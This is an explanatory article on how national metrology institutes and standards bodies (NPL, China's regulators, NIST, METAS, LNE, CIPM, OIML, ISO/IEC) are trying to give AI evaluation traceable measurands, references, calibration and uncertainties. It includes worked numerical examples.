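Metrology institutes use AI in their own work and also measure AI systems. A laboratory might use AI to find odd readings from thousands of thermometers, or it might test how often an AI system misreads X-rays. Institutes often announce both kinds of work together, but only measuring AI helps a buyer compare two systems.

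### What laboratories can already trace

Some quantities that matter for AI have SI units, and laboratories can measure them with existing methods. Electricity use is the simplest example. A technician connects a power meter between the server and the mains. A laboratory has calibrated this meter against a more accurate one, and the chain of calibrations continues through a national institute to the SI. If the server draws 6 kW on average while a model answers 500 questions in 20 minutes, it uses 2 kWh, or 4 Wh per question. If the meter's expanded uncertainty is 1%, the result is 4.00 ± 0.04 Wh per question.

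The definition of the measurand affects the result much more than the choice of meter does. If cooling and other equipment in the building add 30%, the figure is 5.2 Wh. A server that handles many requests at once uses less energy per request, so the definition must also specify the load. Developers often rely on sensors built into the chips, which they can calibrate against a traceable meter. If a sensor shows 475 W when the meter shows 500 W, the developer multiplies the sensor's readings near that load by 1.05.

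Computing speed is the number of operations divided by the time they take. The time is easy to trace, but the number depends on which operations people agree to count, since a chip may do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

This can have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. Suppose a developer trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips, each of which can do 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips average 40% of that speed, the total is 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold, but if they average 38%, it is 0.98 × 10²⁵, just below. An institute could certify the chips' maximum speed, but whether the model crossed the threshold would still depend on the developer's records of how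 heavily the chips were used.

Metrologists can also calibrate AI systems whose output is a physical quantity. Suppose a program measures the time between two points in a heartbeat from an electrical recording. If researchers feed it an artificial signal in which that time is exactly 400 milliseconds and it gives 412, its error for that signal is 12 milliseconds. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* lists European projects on automated heart recordings, breast scans, wearable sensors and the classification of pollen. In these fields, at least the input often comes from an instrument that somebody can calibrate, while a chatbot's advice has no such connection to a physical unit.

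### Britain's Centre for AI Measurement

The British government has paid its national metrology institute, NPL, to work on the harder cases. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's contract notice *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), it chose NPL without a competition and set aside £10.5 million, excluding tax, for the four years from April 2026. That is about £2.6 million a year, enough for about 17 scientists if each costs £150,000 a year including equipment and overheads.

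The contract requires NPL to set up a centre that speeds up the creation of new testing tools, to research good practice and performance measures, to help companies develop and check products for AI *assurance*, and to coordinate the exchange of knowledge, including with other countries. The research is to focus on highly capable systems. When NPL announced the Centre on 29 January 2026, it described assurance as identifying and reducing risks before they affect businesses or the public.

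In September, NPL asked developers, buyers, researchers, regulators and others for evidence about what they couldn't test and what stood in their way. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, explains that the answers would help NPL decide which testing problems its Centre for AI Measurement should address first. The call closed on 9 October, a month before the Centre's official launch on 10 November. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists methods for defining what people are measuring and for quantifying uncertainty as part of the Centre's work. The launch agenda included two short talks by NPL scientists on measurement protocols. A detailed protocol would be an advance on general principles because two laboratories could follow it and compare their results.

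NPL has already published more general guidance. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) discusses the basic phases of testing trustworthiness and argues that the tests should cover more than accuracy. *Getting the Measure of AI* (Hoffmann) presents five principles from an expert meeting hosted by NPL. One is to evaluate an AI system in light of its intended purpose and the consequences of failure. Another is to move from measuring models to measuring their real-world effects.

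An institute can follow these principles and still provide a national reference, which should mean the same thing everywhere, by measuring one part of the answer and leaving the other to the user. Suppose a program for breast scans finds 90% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of healthy women. The table shows what happens when two clinics each use it on 10,000 women.

| | Screening clinic | Specialist clinic |
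|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 900 |
| False alarms | 495 | 450 |
| Chance that an alarm is correct | 15% | 67% |

The last row depends on the clinic's patients, so no institute can certify it for the whole country. The 90% and the 95% vary much less from clinic to clinic, and each clinic can combine them with its own share of women who have cancer. They may still change if a clinic uses a different scanner, so the institute would have to check the effect of that.

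NPL also tests how well police facial recognition systems work on different groups of people. These tests suit a metrology institute unusually well. The measurand can be specific, such as the share of people not on a watch list who trigger an alarm at a given setting. The reference is the volunteers' known identities rather than an expert's opinion. The uncertainty can be calculated from the number of volunteers. If none of n people triggers a false alarm, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 5%. The testers therefore need 3,000 people without a false alarm to show that the rate is below one in 1,000, and 18,000 to show it separately for six groups.

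In its position paper, NPL says it aims to offer an on-demand service for specific aspects of AI systems. AI companies might want this service, but it is still a plan. The paper also says that metrology institutes could supply standard datasets. Other laboratories could use such a dataset to check their tests if it came with an assigned value and an uncertainty.

### China's plan for reference data

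China's plan covers more than Britain's and starts from the government's priorities. In May 2026, the market regulator, which is also responsible for metrology, and the national planning commission issued a guideline on building an AI metrology system. Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026) lists its six parts:

- foundational support
- general technology
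- core technology
- technical specifications for metrology
- the metrology service industry
- the use of AI in metrology

The last part is about AI as a tool, while much of the rest is about measuring AI. *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities* (Tang, 2026) reports that the authorities want to measure algorithms, computing efficiency and data quality, and to find ways to monitor what happens inside AI systems. They also want AI performance to be "measurable, comparable and traceable".

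The word "traceable" is ambiguous here. The Xinhua report *两部门布局人工智能计量能力建设* (戴, 2026) uses *kě zhuīsù*, a term people also use for tracking food from farm to shop, whereas Chinese metrologists usually call a chain of calibrations *sùyuán*. The goal may therefore include provenance (a record of where data and programs came from) as well as metrological traceability.

References have a larger role in this plan than in most others. According to Tang, the guideline calls for datasets with "top-tier metrological characteristics", standard reference datasets and test datasets. It also calls for Chinese-designed *measuring standards*, meaning equipment that supplies reference values. The dataset names suggest a hierarchy like the one for weights.

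Medical diagnosis, one of the fields the guideline covers, shows how such a hierarchy could work. Suppose the best dataset has 1,000 scans with diagnoses confirmed by tissue samples. Doctors mark these scans without seeing the diagnoses, and recognise 90% of the tumours and 95% of the healthy cases. The same doctors then mark 20,000 other scans and find tumours in 14% of them. The correction for imperfect graders gives a true share of (0.14 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 10.6%. This assigned value for the larger dataset is linked to the tissue samples, and each step adds uncertainty. A producer who just collected 20,000 scans and called them a reference dataset would have no such link, which is the mistake Li and Plebani warn against.

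China's market regulator has also approved a national technical committee on standard reference data. CCTV News' *全国标准参考数据计量技术委员会获批成立* (2026) compares such data to standard weights and names AI as one of the fields the committee will cover. It reports that China lacks high-quality data in some key areas and is well behind developed countries. The committee will also cover materials science and health, and a reliable table of material properties could help train an AI system without helping anyone test it.

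The regulator next plans to build several research and application centres and run pilot projects, with "smart supervision" and healthcare among the first areas. The guideline covers 14 sectors. A pilot in one hospital network that produced a single dataset with a stated value and uncertainty would be more informative about the approach than starting in all 14 at once.

### American guidance and blind tests

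In the United States, NIST has concentrated on how evaluators should work. In June 2025, the government renamed NIST's AI centre, the US AI Safety Institute, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In early 2026, CAISI published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST invited comments until 31 March in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which described consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge.

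The guide covers a whole class of tests, so evaluators still choose the measurand. It is also voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes, so an evaluator who publishes a score without an uncertainty breaks no rule. Voluntary guidance can still become common practice, and NAAIMES (2026), the international network whose members ran the joint tests, already refers readers to the draft for advice on testing agents.

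The Princeton researchers wrote to NIST about the reliability of agents, which is a separate measurand from the average score. For example, suppose agent A always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 40, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both score 60% on average. If a buyer needs a task done correctly five times in a row, A can do this for 60% of the tasks, but B has only an 8% chance (0.6⁵) on each.

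NIST's report on statistical models, AI 800-3, is a published method that goes further on two of the four questions by distinguishing two kinds of accuracy and giving an uncertainty for each. In July 2025, NIST also published an outline that standards bodies could develop into a standard for testing and validating AI.

Two other NIST programmes test AI systems directly. One of them, ARIA, assesses how systems perform in realistic use. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, ARIA combines experts' annotations with feedback from human testers and arranges the results in a tree, so that evaluators can look at an overall figure or its parts. If experts give a travel assistant 90 points for accuracy and testers give it 60 for usefulness, the overall figure is 75 with equal weights, but 82.5 if the experts' mark counts three times as much. The procedure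 defines the result, as it does for Rockwell hardness, so comparing overall figures makes sense only if the weights are the same.

The other programme, AITE, starts with models that process both images and text. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST tests these models on data they could not have seen before. This protects against leaked questions, though the data could leak once NIST sends it to a model on someone else's servers.

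AITE tests customers' models but doesn't calibrate the tests that customers run themselves. NIST could turn it into something closer to a calibration service by also testing a few open-weight models and publishing their results with uncertainties. A company could then run one of these models on its own test of the same skill. If the model scored 62% ± 3 on the blind data and 70% on the company's test, the difference would suggest that the company's questions are easier or its grader more lenient. To find out which, the company would need access to some of NIST's questions or to answers that NIST had graded.

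### Checking AI like a shop scale

METAS, the Swiss metrology institute, has proposed that laboratories verify AI systems before use and again at regular intervals (Zeuner and Couvreur, 2025, *Metrological AI Reliability Verification*). This is more like the work of an inspector who visits a shop. The proposal covers AI used in metrology, for example in an instrument that measures, raises an alarm or predicts when a machine needs repair. It also involves measuring AI, because a laboratory would have to test a system to verify it.

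One proposal divides inspection into three areas: the environment in which the system operates, its behaviour, and the competence of the person using it. Inspectors would look at each area in five phases, from design to disposal, for a total of 15 steps. At each step they would check whether the developer has protected relevant properties, such as transparency, fairness and privacy, or, for a measuring instrument, low uncertainty.

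Zeuner and Couvreur argue that a buyer can't assume an AI system will keep its original properties after installation. A system that continues to learn can change by itself, and even a fixed one can become less accurate, for example if it reads gas meters from photographs and the gas company installs a new kind of meter. Periodic checks would catch both problems if the inspectors used recent photographs. To show that the system misreads fewer than one meter in 1,000, they would again need about 3,000 photographs without an error.

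The plan's weakness is that it leaves much of the specification to the manufacturer. Because written standards take so long, Zeuner and Couvreur suggest that the company paying for the test should bring its own list of requirements, and manufacturers may interpret the required properties themselves. One company could promise 99% correct readings and another 95%, and both could pass. Under OIML's limits for shop scales, by contrast, every scale of the same class has to meet the same limit. The Swiss scheme was still under development in 2025, and it would need common limits for each use before two certificates could mean the same thing.

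TraCIM, a service run by the German institute PTB, provides test data for ordinary software that evaluates measurements. Zeuner and Couvreur suggest that their scheme could build on TraCIM, which shows what a finished version could look like. Suppose a program has to fit a circle to measured points and return its radius, a clearly defined measurand. An institute gives it points at (5, 0), (3, 4), (−3, 4) and (0, −5) millimetres. These lie exactly on a circle with a radius of 5 mm, so the reference value is known from mathematics. If the program returns 5.0003 mm, its error is 0.3 micrometres.

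An institute could use the same method for AI tasks with a computable answer, but it works less well when experts have to judge the answer. Even for computable tasks, an AI system's success with one set of points is weaker evidence of success with others, because the system may not apply the same formula each time.

Since 2021, LNE in France has certified the processes by which companies design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI systems. Such certification can show that a company follows a sensible procedure, but it doesn't assign a value to any particular model. BIPM's *NMI Directors’ Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology* describes a talk in which LNE's Agnès Delaborde discussed bias, uncertainty and the certification of generative AI models themselves. PTB's Tobias Schäffter spoke about reference data for AI at the same meeting.

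### Committees and written standards

Metrologists will need international agreement for a British result to mean the same thing in Japan. For this purpose, a CIPM forum on digitalisation has set up a task group on AI, with a chair from the Czech Metrology Institute. BIPM's *FORUM-MD Task Group on Building Safe and Trustworthy AI* gives the group's terms of reference, which the forum approved on 21 February 2025. They cover both the use of AI in metrology and services for assessing AI.

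The group is to advise CIPM on good practice in traceability, uncertainty and bias for AI algorithms, identify gaps in existing guidance, and consult JCGM, which publishes the GUM and the VIM. It will also compare current AI metrics with metrological methods and write a shared vocabulary, noting where the two fields use the same word differently. "Calibration" is an obvious candidate. Without such a vocabulary, the two parties to a contract for a "calibrated" AI system could each have a different meaning in mind.

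The group met four times between November 2025 and June 2026. In April, OIML's *Examples of international activities* (2026) announced that one of the group's first products, an overview of AI regulation from a metrologist's point of view, was coming soon. The page, from OIML's own AI subgroup, also lists work by the OECD, the Chinese government and a consortium on AI quality. Such a list helps inspectors find out who is doing what. OIML usually sets limits that every instrument of a certain class must meet, which would be harder to write for AI.

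ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have published more finished documents than the metrology bodies. Their 2022 joint specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213, covers the performance of programs that sort things into classes, such as spam filters. If a filter receives 1,000 messages, 100 of them spam, and flags 90 of the spam messages and 30 ordinary ones, it has caught 90% of the spam, and 75% of the messages it flagged are spam.

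| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (90 + 870)/1,000 | 96% |
| Precision (share of flagged messages that are spam) | 90/120 | 75% |
| Recall (share of spam that the filter flags) | 90/100 | 90% |

A specification that fixes such formulas prevents one company from reporting 96% and another 75% for equally good filters. It does not specify which messages to use, so the companies could still get different results by choosing easy or difficult ones. ISO/IEC 25059, from 2023, is broader. It describes quality characteristics for AI systems, such as robustness and transparency, but an evaluator still needs a test to measure any of them.

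Chinese experts led the development of ISO/IEC 5259-4, a standard for managing data used to train AI. Yicai's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026) reports that European bodies have adopted it as a technical reference for assessing AI systems in more than 30 countries and will apply it to data collection, labelling and quality control. Its adoption shows that countries can agree on written rules for AI despite political differences, but agreeing on a reference value would require them to measure something together and get the same result.

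### The attempts compared

The answers to the four questions look like this. Energy use is included to show what an established measurement looks like.

| Attempt | Stage | Specifies a measurand? | Supplies a reference with an assigned value? | Offers calibration? | Requires a stated uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use of AI hardware | In use | Yes, once the load and the equipment are defined | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a traceable result |
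| NPL's Centre for AI Measurement | Launched in November 2026 | Methods are an aim | Standard datasets are an idea | On-demand service planned by NPL | Methods are an aim |
| China's guideline | Plan, with pilots to follow | Planned for several fields | Planned datasets and measuring standards | Centres planned | No announced rule |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Public draft in early 2026 | Evaluator's choice | No | No | No, voluntary |
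| NIST AI 800-3 | Published method | Yes, two kinds of accuracy | No | No | Gives methods, but no obligation |
| NIST's AITE | Testing programme | Performance on NIST's tasks | Blind data, but no announced reference value | Tests models only | No announced rule |
| LNE's process certification | In use | No, covers procedures | No | No | Not for a model's score |
| METAS's verification scheme | Proposal, mainly for AI used in metrology | Manufacturer's choice | No | Verification planned | Low uncertainty is one possible requirement |
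| CIPM forum's task group | Committee work | Vocabulary and guidance planned | No | No | Guidance planned |
| OIML's AI subgroup | Committee work | No | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Published specification | Yes, for classification | No | No | No reference value to compare with |

The attempts so far have made the most progress on measurands and uncertainty, which a good document can largely provide. References and calibration need an organisation that stores the reference, measures it repeatedly, answers customers' questions and replaces it when it wears out. The League of Nations' health organisation and then WHO have done this for insulin for about a century. None of the AI programmes in the table does this yet for the ability or behaviour of a general-purpose model.

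### Companies' benchmarks and public institutes

While public bodies plan their references, companies have published many benchmarks and call some of them standards. The researchers Abdu and Jacobs have criticised companies for using the language of standards in this way. The word "standard" can suggest that somebody independent has checked the test, although it may only mean that many people use it.

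The distinction matters because developers compete on these scores. Suppose two equally good models each have an even chance of coming out ahead on any of ten independent benchmarks. Each developer then has a 95% chance of leading on at least three. It can announce that its model is ahead on three "industry standards", and every number will be correct. A developer that writes its own benchmark has even more freedom, because it chooses the questions, the grader and the publication date.

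NPL argues in its position paper that public institutes should do this work. They don't sell AI models, so they can serve competing companies without an interest in who wins. They also have long experience with uncertainty and traceability, and belong to an international network that can make results comparable across borders. NPL is arguing for its own role, and the paper is not evidence that the approach works for AI. But metrology institutes regularly compare results and publish the differences, so others are likely to notice if one gets the kilogram wrong, which is a better reason to trust them than their good intentions.

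NPL acknowledges that careful work takes time and that public institutes have far less money and fewer staff than large technology companies. It thinks the institutes shouldn't try to compete with these companies or continuously certify AI systems, and that most of them lack expertise in the social effects of AI. A reference that takes three years to develop could be too easy for every new model by the time it appears. This objection is strongest for tests of general ability. Facial recognition and breast scans change more slowly, and mistakes in these areas affect people in ways regulators already understand.

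Public institutes also need access to what they measure. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on developers' goodwill to test them before release. A company that dislikes a result could refuse to cooperate next time. An institute can test open-weight models, and commercial ones already on sale, without the company's cooperation, but by then it is too late to help decide whether to release them.

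The human insulin standard began with a company's gift of crystals, and the work could be divided in a similar way for AI evaluation. An AI company could donate a set of unpublished questions or the weights of an old model. A public institute would store the donation, arrange for several laboratories to measure it, and publish the value with its uncertainty. The company would still know the questions, so its own models would have to be tested on a different set.
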